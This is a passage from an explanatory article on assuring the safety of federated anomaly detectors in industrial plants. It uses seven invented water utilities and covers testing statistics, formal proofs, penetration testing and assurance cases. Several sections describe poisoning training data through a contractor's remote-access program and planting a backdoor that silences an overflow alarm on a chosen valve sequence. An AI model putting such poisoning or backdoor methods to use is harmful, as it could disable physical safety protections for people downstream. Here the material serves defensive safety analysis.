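# Unknown attack paths and untested failures in the safety assurance of industrial federated learning

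## Federated learning in industrial plants and what assuring its safety means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several organisations hold separately. Each plant or utility keeps its raw records on site and trains the model on them there. It sends a central server only the resulting changes in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The server combines these changes and sends a common model back.

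Industrial operators want federated learning because a single plant rarely has enough data to train a model well. It runs within a narrow range of conditions, records few incidents and has almost no examples of attacks. Other plants' records are hard to share because they are commercially sensitive or subject to security law. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortage in critical infrastructure such as water treatment, where a detector trained at one facility works poorly at another.

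Nobody at the central server can see the records behind a plant's contribution, so nobody there can check them. An operator who wants to rely on the shared model in a pumping station has to use other evidence to argue that the model is safe. Most of that evidence comes from tests, simulations and analyses done before the model is put into operation.

### One training round

Take seven water utilities, A to G, which jointly train a model to detect abnormal pump and valve behaviour. The utilities are invented, and so are the figures about them. Each one is a *site* (the technical literature says "client"), the central server is the *aggregator*, and the combined model is the *global model*. Training runs in rounds. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, describe the usual sequence:

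1. Every site trains the current global model on its own data. In the example the model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce short stretches of normal sensor readings: flows, tank levels, pump and valve states.
2. Every site sends its *update* to the aggregator. The update is the change in parameters that local training produced, $\Delta_i = \theta_{t,i} - \theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ stands for the global model's parameters in round $t$ and $\theta_{t,i}$ for the parameters that site $i$ reached from there.
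3. The aggregator waits until all updates have arrived and combines them into a new global model.
4. The aggregator returns the new global model to all sites, and the next round begins.

The best-known rule for the third step is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017. It is a weighted mean in which each site's parameters count in proportion to its share of the data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\theta_{t,i}, \qquad N = \sum_{i=1}^{K} n_i$$

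Here $K$ is the number of sites, $n_i$ the number of training examples at site $i$ and $N$ the total. Because the shares $n_i/N$ add up to one, the rule is equivalent to adding the weighted updates to the current model: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_i (n_i/N)\,\Delta_i$. Suppose utility A holds 30% of the data, B 20%, C 15%, D and E 10% each, F 8% and G 7%. If training at A raises one parameter from 2.0 to 2.4 and the other six sites leave it at 2.0, the new global value is 2.0 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 2.12. The same change at G alone would move it only to 2.028. The weights depend only on how much data each site holds, not on whether the readings were correct, which leaves room for *poisoning*, the corruption of local data or updates so that the global model learns something wrong.

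After the last training round, each utility runs the finished model on live readings. The model reproduces each stretch of readings, and a large error means that the stretch does not resemble the normal operation the model learned. An error above a set threshold triggers an alarm.

The updates travel from a plant's *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, to a server outside the plant. Engineers commonly plan OT security with the Purdue model, a reference architecture that arranges a plant's networks in levels, from sensors at the bottom to office systems at the top, with guarded crossings between them. Imperatrice and Romano (2026), in *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that this architecture does not account for the flow of updates, which crosses several levels in every round.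 A firewall can register the exchange but cannot interpret what the parameters encode. Their concern is privacy, since the aggregator receives every site's update before averaging obscures it, and whoever runs the aggregator could infer production cycles or maintenance states. The gap also matters for safety, because a security review based on the Purdue model can leave out the one connection that joins all the plants.

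### Advice, alarms and control settings

*Requirements for Using Federated Learning in Manufacturing Supply Chains* (Kallisch and Gómez) reviews 21 publications and lists predictive maintenance, quality control and production optimisation among the most promising uses. Energy research also covers intrusion detection, demand profiles and state estimation, which is the calculation of a grid's condition from its measurements. *Federated Learning-Based State Estimation for Integrated Transmission–Distribution Networks*, a thesis from TU Delft, proposes that transmission and distribution operators train a shared state estimator. In the water sector, *An Enhanced Federated Machine Learning Approach for Decentralized Water Contamination Detection* (Kumar, Soni and Upadhyay, 2026) applies federated learning to contamination, and Nijsse and colleagues built a detector of abnormal process behaviour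 much like the one in the example. How much harm a wrong output can do depends less on the sector than on what is done with it.

Some models only inform a person. AI Sweden's *Future electricity grids created with federated machine learning* describes a project that ran from October 2024 to October 2025 and aimed at load profiles, standard curves of how much electricity a type of customer draws over time. AI Sweden counts about 170 local grid operators in the country, and the smaller ones in particular lack the data to forecast well alone. If a profile is wrong, a planner may choose the wrong cable size, but months pass between the forecast and the cable's installation. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) note in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* that IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, can still apply to a decision-support tool if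 wrong results may affect safety.

A model that raises an alarm leaves less time, and it can err in two ways. It can miss an event, so the operator gets no warning, or raise a false alarm, which prompts someone to interfere with healthy equipment. The seven utilities' detector is a model of this kind.

When a model's output feeds a controller, nobody may have time to intervene. *Opportunities of Federated Learning in Connected, Cooperative and Automated Industrial Systems* (Savazzi, Nicoli and colleagues, 2021) examines robots that share a workspace with people. A federated model estimates a person's position from radar data, and an industrial controller uses that estimate to decide whether the robot makes an emergency stop or takes another path. If the model places the person in the wrong zone, the robot may keep moving towards them.

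An alarm can become a control action without any change to the model. If a utility wires the alarm to stop the pump automatically, perhaps to avoid staffing a night shift, it has changed how the model is used, and the evidence gathered for the alarm does not cover the new use.

### How much is in operation

The clearest industrial deployment is in electronics manufacturing. Siemens' *General, yet specific* (2026) describes federated learning at the company's plants in Amberg and Erlangen, where the automated cameras that inspect circuit boards had missed defects and rejected flawless boards. Each plant trains a model locally, and a platform from the software firm Katulu combines the updates in a public cloud. Siemens and Katulu's *Federated Learning in Industry* (2023) had already presented an implementation in electronics manufacturing. Both accounts come from companies with a commercial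 interest in the technology.

The case is also easy in some respects, since one company owns both plants. Even so, Siemens reports that production lines and temperatures differ enough between them to make a single global model a compromise. Data whose statistical distribution differs from site to site is called *heterogeneous data*. A patented version that keeps some parameters local is still in the laboratory, and the extension to other plants, including some in China, is still to come.

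Federated learning is less widely adopted between organisations. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects between May and September 2025. Eleven worked on systems in production and ten on proofs of concept, but their fields were healthcare, finance, machine-learning research or platforms for several domains, and none named energy or water as their main application. Fraunhofer ISI's *Is the future of AI really federated?* (2025) similarly reports few larger convincing uses, and software that works technically but that nobody has yet proven feasible in practice. As a counterexample from research computing, *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes an operational system in which three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration jointly train large language models. This shows that separate institutions can run federated learning together,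 although the system does not control industrial equipment.

*From Simulation to Cross-Silo Cloud Deployment*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, describes how a project moves from a trial with synthetic data to a test with representative data, then to a governed pilot, for which someone signs a decision on the remaining risk, and only then to production. Energy and water projects are mostly at the early stages. The Swedish project aimed at a prototype, and Vinnova's *The power grid of the future created with federated machine learning* lists a grant of 328,240 kronor to investigate how the method can apply to grid data and what that requires. The Delft thesis tests its estimator on a digital twin, a simulated copy, of the Dutch transmission system. Imperatrice and Romano are still building their smart-grid testbed, an emulated network fed with recorded energy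 data. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is closer to practice, but it begins by noting that researchers have done little to establish whether the method is feasible for grids.

Nijsse and colleagues have better data than most, because two of their three data sets come from physical test plants. One is a small plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute, but the ten "utilities" in that experiment are all slices of its history. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) argues that dividing one data set this way, a common practice, does not reproduce the differences in equipment, raw materials and control policies between real plants. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026) adds that simulations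 may overstate performance and that deployments on physical hardware remain scarce.

*RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis et al., 2026) proposes a system for European electricity grid operators that combines anomaly detection, a digital twin of the grid and a tamper-evident log. The system would carry out low-risk responses automatically and ask an operator to confirm high-impact ones. Federated learning would use attack patterns seen by one grid operator to improve the detectors of all the others. However, the paper classes federated learning as an optional extension and rates its own support for it as partial.

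Their first benchmark ran on a laptop in under five minutes, using standard test grids and simple stand-ins for several components. In the main detection test, on the smallest of these grids, the best of three detectors had a 0.82 chance of ranking a manipulated sample above a clean one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They did not train a federated model in any of the experiments, and they leave that evaluation, including resistance to poisoning, to the coming pilots. They also state that the benchmark does not validate a deployment at a national operator.

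A utility that wants to adopt a federated detector in 2026 therefore has almost no operating history to use. It has to base its safety argument on work done before adoption.

### The seven utilities and their tanks

At each of the seven utilities, a training computer reads the sensor data archive in the OT network. It opens an encrypted connection through a guarded intermediate zone to the aggregator, which the utilities' joint service company runs in a rented data centre. The utilities have no direct connections to each other. The global model returns by the same route and raises alarms on the control-room screen, and operators decide how to respond.

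Utilities A to D maintain their own equipment. E, F and G are small, and one contractor maintains the pump controllers, flow meters and training computers of all three, using the same technicians and remote-access program. This arrangement is realistic. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Philip Stupak of ISC2, an association of security professionals, as saying that small US utilities typically have one to three technical employees and rely heavily on contractors. The network drawing shows the seven utilities connected only through the aggregator, but E, F and G are also connected through their shared contractor.

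Now consider a storage tank at utility B with a floor area of 200 square metres. By conservation of mass, the floor area times the rate at which the level changes equals inflow minus outflow:

$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt} = Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}$$

At night the pump delivers 180 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 60, so the level should rise by (180 − 60)/200 = 0.6 metres an hour. Suppose the level sensor sticks at its evening reading. The controller should stop the pump when the reading reaches a set level, but the stuck reading never does, so with 1.2 metres to spare the tank overflows after two hours. A good detector would raise an alarm well before then, because a constant reading is inconsistent with the metered flows.

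If the model misses the anomaly, the water may flood electrical equipment or carry chlorine into a stream. If a sensor sticks at a high reading instead, the pump stays off, the tank drains and pressure in the mains falls. Hydrants and hospitals then lose supply, and dirty groundwater can enter the pipes through leaks. A false alarm can do harm too, because the operator may stop a working pump and cause the drop in pressure that the alarm was supposed to prevent. Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez (2026) note in *Balancing the trilemma* that, with anomaly detectors generally, frequent false alarms wear people down. An operator who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a real one.

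### From security breach to safety hazard

Sovrano and Masetti define *safety* as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. *Security* is protection against deliberate interference. In office computing, security mainly means keeping data confidential, correct and available. Pinto and colleagues argue that in a plant, protecting data is a means of protecting the physical process. An overflowing tank does the same harm to people downstream whether the sensor stuck or somebody falsified its reading.

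A breach can create a hazard directly through the control loop, in which a controller uses sensor measurements to operate pumps or valves. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a controller that receives false sensor data and dangerously over-pressurises a pipeline. Attackers do reach this kind of equipment. Nijsse and colleagues cite a late 2023 advisory in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that attackers were exploiting Unitronics controllers at municipal water authorities.

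A federated detector adds a slower route to harm. Someone who corrupts the training data at one site may train the shared model to treat a dangerous pattern of readings as normal. No accident follows right away, but Nijsse and colleagues call such a detector an immediate safety failure where it protects physical infrastructure. They are right, because the protection is lost as soon as the model is distributed. The loss only becomes visible when the pattern occurs, perhaps months later and at another utility.

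### The safety argument before switch-on

Before the seven utilities switch the detector on, they need an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. In it, they claim that the detector raises an alarm within ten minutes whenever a tank level contradicts the metered flows at any of the seven utilities, and that no single corrupted site can prevent the alarm. A *defeater* is a specific reason why such a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, the ten-minute claim has a defeater if the level sensors at F report only every fifteen minutes.

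The utilities support the claims with *design-stage evidence*, which is the tests, simulations, analyses and proofs that engineers produce before operation. One item is a simulation of all seven sites on a single computing cluster, which *Experiences Building Enterprise-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning to Power AI for Science* (2025) describes as a typical first phase of a federated project. The others are a replay of two years of recorded readings, a list of twelve attacks with a test for each, and a mathematical proof about the aggregation rule. The *tested boundary* is the set of components, connections, operating conditions and attacks that this evidence covers. It includes two mild winters but not a week of hard frost with burst mains. It also excludes the contractor's remote-access program, because the people who listed the attacks worked from the network drawing, which does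 not show the program.

Suppose that program contains a *zero-day vulnerability*, a flaw unknown to the supplier and the defender, for which no fix exists when an attacker exploits it. The flaw causes harm only as part of an *attack path*, a sequence of steps that leads an attacker from an entry point to the equipment or function at stake. One path goes from a contractor's laptop through the remote-access program to the training computer at E, where the attacker alters the training data. E's update carries the effect to the aggregator, and the next global model carries it to Utility A, which has never dealt with the contractor. The alarm in A's control room then no longer sounds for a certain valve pattern.

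The contractor can also disable several sites without an attacker. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of sending bad data in a given week. If the sites were independent, E, F and G would all do so in the same week about once in a million weeks. But if the technicians install the same faulty meter software at all three, the chance that they all send bad data is the chance of one bad installation. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several components that the analysis treated as independent. Kekatos and colleagues describe a hypothetical malicious version in electricity supply, where a firmware update sits unnoticed in a cluster of solar inverters for months, then disconnects tens of megawatts during a storm.

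*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all chosen protections are in place. The utilities can fit each tank with a float switch that stops the pump at a fixed height without relying on a model, but the tank will still overflow if the alarm fails after the switch has corroded. No design removes residual risk entirely, because parts fail and people make mistakes. Sovrano and Masetti also quote the observation that "no piece of software design can foresee every operational possibility".

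An engineer can estimate how often float switches corrode. It is much harder to estimate the likelihood of an attack that nobody listed, such as the path through the contractor's laptop, or of a failure in conditions that nobody tested, such as the week of frost. The seven utilities need to know what they can conclude about each from design-stage evidence.

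## What tests and proofs before deployment can establish

Suppose the utilities' two years of recorded readings contain 60 episodes in which a tank level contradicted the metered flows, and in the replay the detector raised an alarm within ten minutes every time. The detector could still miss one in twenty such episodes.

### What a test without failures shows

Each episode is a *demand*, an occasion on which the detector has to act. Let $p$ be the probability that it fails on a demand. If $p$ is constant and the demands are independent, the detector gets through $n$ demands without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A detector that misses one episode in twenty would therefore pass this 60-episode test with probability $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%.

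The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean test has only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. With 60 demands the limit is 4.9%. The 95% means that a detector worse than the limit would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this detector is better than the limit, because that also depends on what the utilities had reason to believe about it beforehand.

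To show that the detector misses fewer than one episode in 1,000, the utilities need about 3,000 demands without a failure. Their archives supply 30 a year, so this would take a century of records. The episodes must also differ from each other. If 40 of the 60 came from one sensor at C that kept sticking, the test contains little more than 21 separate cases, and the limit rises to about 13%.

For equipment that works continuously, engineers state a failure rate per hour. The probability that a system with failure rate $\lambda$ runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ reaches 3. Demonstrating a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour or lower with 95% confidence therefore takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. Seven sites running the same version in parallel would still need almost 500 years.

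IEC 61508 contains targets of this size. It assigns each *safety function*, an action such as an emergency shutdown that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, one of four *safety integrity levels* (SIL) for how reliably it must work. An annex to the standard applies the formula above to software that already has an operating history. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the annex's table, which gives these values for 95% confidence:

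| Level | Failure probability per demand | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The demand columns apply to functions that rarely have to act, such as a float switch, and the hourly columns to functions that act often or all the time. The annex's figures are the evidence needed to reach the strict end of each band, so 3,000 demands and 30 million hours both belong to SIL 2. The utilities' detector has no SIL, because its alarm is only advice to an operator. If a utility let the alarm stop the pump as a safety function, the detector would need a SIL, and 60 episodes are far fewer than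 the 300 demands needed for SIL 1.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Aviation and nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a typical aircraft requirement of the time, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in about $10^{10}$ hours. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

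They then looked for ways around the problem. One is to find and remove faults during testing and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the extrapolation required removing 23 faults, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability about $3p^2$. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and one execution a second, the system's failure probability is roughly $10^{-8}$ per hour, using components that engineers can feasibly test.

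The result holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the hourly figure could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100. Testing cannot settle whether the assumption is true. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, even though that rate may be a thousand times the rate expected of independent versions. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

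The same mistake is easy to make with federated models. Utility A might keep a detector trained only on its own data as a check on the global one, and each might miss one episode in 100. An episode that is hard for one detector is probably hard for the other, because A supplies 30% of the data behind the global model and both detectors read the same sensors. Multiplying the two miss rates to get one in 10,000 would therefore probably understate how often both miss the same episode.

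Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same aircraft requirement falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The tank alarm is such a system. A computer could run 30,000 simulated episodes in under an hour, nominally enough for SIL 3, but the result would apply only to the episodes that the simulator produces. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they write that two decades of cheaper computing made very long tests on emulators feasible, and the main doubt moved to whether the test equipment and the program that judges each answer can be trusted.

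### What earlier evidence can add

An engineer rarely starts from nothing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much earlier knowledge can contribute, using Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with observed data. They began with an observer who has no prior knowledge of the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without failure, this observer's probability of a further $t$ hours without failure is

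$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to watch a billion first. Prior belief can shorten the wait, but then nearly all the confidence has to come from that belief. For example, someone who wants even odds of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

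That belief needs a source, such as the development method's track record. If the method has succeeded in all $n$ projects so far and the observer began with no knowledge of its success rate, the expected probability that the next project succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 90% after eight successes. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of similarity between software projects.

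In the following decades, researchers at City, University of London, developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which uses such partial knowledge. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. The conservative version needs only one or two statements that the engineer can defend, and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

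Suppose the engineer can defend only this: with probability $q$, the software contains no relevant fault at all. The worst case for a claim that $p$ is at most $p_0$ puts all the remaining belief just above $p_0$, where faulty software is most likely to survive the test. After $n$ clean demands, the probability that the claim is false is then at most

$$\frac{(1-q)(1-p_0)^n}{q+(1-q)(1-p_0)^n}$$

For a limit of one in 1,000 and 95% confidence, a prior probability $q$ = 0.5 that the software is free of faults reduces the number of demands needed only from about 3,000 to 2,940, while $q$ = 0.9 reduces it to about 750. The gain over long periods is larger. Software that is free of faults with 90% probability has at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of further demands, whereas for an observer with no prior knowledge that chance keeps shrinking. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that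 good development practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection", and that standards such as IEC 61508 obscure this by tying practices to failure rates.

This helps with small conventional programs, such as the logic that stops a pump when a float switch closes. It does little for the detector, which learned from examples and has to separate normal from abnormal readings that overlap. Nobody can justify a high probability that such a model never misses an episode, so $q$ is close to zero and the utilities again need 3,000 demands.

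### Attackers and retrained models

Engineers disagree about whether this arithmetic applies to software. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, rejects failure rates for software, while IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence. Daniels and Tudor argue that it does not apply, because software doesn't fatigue or corrode as metal does, and a program that fails in certain circumstances fails every time they recur. Littlewood and others reply that failures are still unpredictable, because nobody knows when those circumstances will recur. That reply is sound, but it means that the randomness comes from the demands, so the bound is valid only while future demands come from the same source as those in the test.

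An attacker breaks that condition by choosing the demands. Suppose the attacker has trained the model to ignore an overflow whenever two particular valves close within four seconds of each other and reopen after nine. This is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by the attacker. If the sequence occurs by chance in one demand out of a million, a test with 3,000 random demands has a 0.3% chance of including it. The test will almost certainly miss the backdoor, and the limit of one in 1,000 will be correct for random demands. The attacker then produces the sequence deliberately, and the alarm fails every time. Daniels and Tudor describe the same problem in conventional software, where malicious code can lie dormant for years until its conditions occur, and no statistical model can account for it.

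Ordinary change also breaks the condition. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. The utilities' two mild winters are a similar case, in which frost is the untested condition.

Retraining produces a different model from the one that engineers tested. Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim applies only to the tested version, on the same hardware and with the same pattern of use. After any change, testing must start over unless somebody can show that the earlier results are still valid. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by learned models, takes the same position on evidence gathered before a material change to the configuration.

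If the seven utilities retrain every month, each version runs for about 730 hours per site, or 5,110 hours across all seven, before the next one replaces it. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/5,110 per hour, or one failure in about 70 days of operation, and the evidence starts again from zero the following month. The utilities should replay the 60 episodes on every new version, since this takes little effort and catches gross errors, but each replay supports the same 4.9% limit. Twelve replays in a year do not amount to 720 demands, because they repeat the same episodes. If anyone adjusts the training after seeing the results, the later replays provide weaker evidence than the first.

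### What a formal proof covers

A proof can cover every case of a certain kind, which testing cannot. Guendouzi, Ouchani and colleagues (2024) used this approach for industrial federated learning in *Ensuring the federation correctness*. They note that engineers had already formally verified other industrial control systems, but that proposals for federated frameworks lacked a rigorous check of how the participants behave. They therefore verified FedGA-Meta, a framework they had published earlier.

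The researchers described the framework as a labelled transition system, a set of states and the steps between them. They wrote the requirements for reliable and correct operation in timed computation tree logic, a formal language for stating what must, may or must never happen, and within what time. They then used Uppaal, a software tool for systems with clocks, to simulate the framework in a range of operating scenarios and to check the requirements by *model checking*, which examines every state that the described framework can reach. They report that the framework met its requirements.

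In a rough model of the seven utilities, each site can be idle, training, sending or waiting, and the aggregator can be collecting, combining or distributing. That makes $4^7 \times 3$, or 49,152, combinations, not counting clock values. Engineers would typically require that the system never reaches a deadlock, in which every participant waits for another, and that each round ends within a set time, such as two hours. The checker would soon find a fault in the simple sequence from the previous section. The aggregator waits for all updates, so if F loses its connection, the round never ends. The tool would return the exact steps that lead to the fault, and the engineers could add a time limit. A test might miss this fault if no connection failed while it was running.

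A description like this represents the arrival of an update as an event but leaves out the thousands of numbers inside it. If an attacker alters the training data at E, E still trains, sends its update on time and receives the next model, so the round satisfies every requirement. The description also leaves out the contractor's remote-access program unless someone adds it. Theorems about aggregation rules do cover the numbers in the updates, but they rely on assumptions about how many sites are corrupt and how similar the sites' data are.

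Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proofs. A proof can contain an error, and they expected better tools to reduce this problem. The problem they regarded as deeper is that a proof always concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and better tools do not guarantee that the description matches the plant. Nearly two decades later, they complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

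Proving something about the trained detector is harder. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that direct verification of large neural networks runs into severe problems of scale and specification. The utilities' autoencoder is small, so scale may be manageable, but nobody can write a complete formal definition of abnormal pump behaviour. Engineers could instead try to prove a narrower property, such as that a constant level reading always pushes the model's error above the alarm threshold for a given range of inflows and outflows. Even then, Zheng and colleagues argue, a proved property of a model gives practical assurance only once someone connects it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its surroundings. In this case, the operator must also see the alarm and the flow meters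 must work.

### Where a penetration test stops

In a *penetration test*, specialists attack the real system as an intruder would, with the owner's permission, and report the weaknesses they find. They can try most things in an office network, but in OT the test itself can cause an accident.

*Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology*, by Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues, describes two ways that scanning tools can disrupt industrial control systems. The tools generate traffic that delays messages on the control network or causes them to be dropped. They can also send data that a controller is unable to process, so that it runs out of memory or crashes. If that controller operates a pump or a valve, the physical process changes, which may endanger lives. Old equipment is especially vulnerable because manufacturers designed it to withstand heat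 and dust rather than heavy data traffic. In the researchers' earlier trials on controllers from Siemens, Allen-Bradley and other makers, some tools reliably disabled devices, although most did not.

For this reason, most research on OT security testing has moved from live plants to testbeds or digital twins. Testbeds are good for finding flaws in a single device, including previously unknown flaws. But they are usually much smaller than the real plant, so they do not reproduce the interactions between large groups of devices. Digital twins are cheaper and more flexible than testbeds, but less suited to finding vulnerabilities.

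Staves and colleagues propose a way to test more of the live system without accepting every risk. For each part of the process, the testers pair a parameter with a guide word to find possible deviations, such as "more level" for a water tank that overflows or "no flow" for a pipe. They then work backwards to the events that could cause each deviation, including the effects of their own tools, and estimate how likely and how severe each event is. Finally, they assign the risks to layers of the plant, using the Purdue model combined with defence in depth. The risk at each layer determines what the testers may do there. They can usually scan an office server aggressively, but they may have to limit themselves to passive observation of a pump controller or not test it at all.

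The framework's worked example is a water tank with a real Siemens controller and operator panel, and a simulated pump, valve and level sensor. Industry experts interviewed about the framework considered it usable in practice. Their approval is reasonable support for a planning method, but it does not measure how many weaknesses the resulting tests find or miss.

For the seven utilities, a sensible test might cover the aggregator, the guarded intermediate zone and a spare training computer, but exclude the live pump controllers. It would also exclude the contractor's laptops, because the contractor is not a party to the agreement. If the testers found no route from the data centre to a pump, the utilities would learn something useful about the systems tested, but not whether an intruder could reach a pump by starting from the laptops.

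### The claim of assurance for the whole lifetime

Jamieson et al. (2023), in *HVA_CPS proposal*, are more optimistic about analysis at the design stage. Their method looks for *hazardous vulnerabilities*, combinations of weaknesses that let an attacker manipulate both the control system and the protection system, so that a dangerous condition arises and the protection does not respond. They claim that rigorous analysis for these vulnerabilities during design permits "assurance of their absence throughout the remaining system lifecycle", which, if true, would remove much of the difficulty described so far.

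Their example is a generator connected to an electricity grid. If it connects out of step, large currents and twisting forces can destroy it, as happened to a 28-tonne generator in a US test in 2007. A protective relay normally disconnects it in time. An attacker who raises the relay's current limit and also reprograms the device that synchronises the generator can defeat both safeguards.

The method starts with the losses the operator wants to avoid and works back to the control actions that could cause them. For each action, the analyst asks whether it would be hazardous to omit it, perform it, perform it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon. Next, the analyst builds a detailed computer model of the devices, programs, connections and defences. A programming language for attacks supplies the steps an intruder could take, over 100 in the trial.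 Software assembles these steps into a graph of all routes from a chosen entry point and searches for the quickest routes to a hazardous action. It measures speed by the time a skilled attacker would need for each step, using estimates from interviews with penetration testers.

This is a considerable advance on a list of attacks written by hand. An earlier case study used a related tool to model part of a generator's control system. The model had 270 components and about 500 relationships, more than a person could trace reliably. The search also finds choke points that many attack routes pass through, which shows an operator where one improvement will block the most attacks. Some empirical evidence supports the approach. For six systems in a cyber defence exercise, the break-in times predicted by a predecessor of the tool correlated with the times participants took.

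The exhaustive search covers only the computer model, and Jamieson et al. acknowledge that deciding what goes into the model rests on human judgement. Analysts also specify the attacker's abilities and entry point in advance. They can account for unknown weaknesses by entering a probability that a component has an undiscovered flaw, but only if the model includes that component and they have a plausible probability for it. For the assurance to remain valid, they must revise the model whenever the plant changes. Jamieson et al. suggest that network monitoring data could largely automate these revisions, but say they have not demonstrated this. They had not applied the complete method to any one system, though they had tried each step on at least one.

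The method can therefore show only that, in the system as modelled, an attacker with the stated abilities has no route to the listed hazardous actions. It cannot show that the model is complete and will stay complete, which the claim about the remaining lifetime requires. If the seven utilities built their model from the network drawing, the search would miss the route from the contractor's laptop to E's training data until they added the remote-access program. The analysts would also have to add altering training data as an attack step and a missed alarm as a hazard, because the published example deals with commands to equipment.

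### Recording the gaps in an assurance case

The utilities now have several pieces of evidence, each valid within different limits. They can track these limits with Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users divide the main claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each and search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. They can refute a defeater with further evidence or, if it proves correct, change the system or weaken the claim. Any defeater they can neither refute nor remove stays in the case as a *residual doubt*, and someone must decide whether it is acceptable.

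The utilities' record might look like this:

| Claim | Defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds within ten minutes | Level sensors at F report every fifteen minutes | Correct; F now reports every minute |
| The detector misses at most one episode in twenty | The replay contains no week of hard frost | Residual doubt; claim limited to frost-free operation |
| No route leads from the aggregator to a pump controller | The penetration test left out live controllers | Partly refuted by a test on a spare controller; doubt remains about interactions |
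| No single corrupted site can prevent the alarm | One contractor maintains E, F and G | Correct; the claim is too narrow, because three sites may fail together |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to express overall confidence as a number. They applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an advanced AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. Multiplying the seven confidence levels together gives a similar result, 95.2%.

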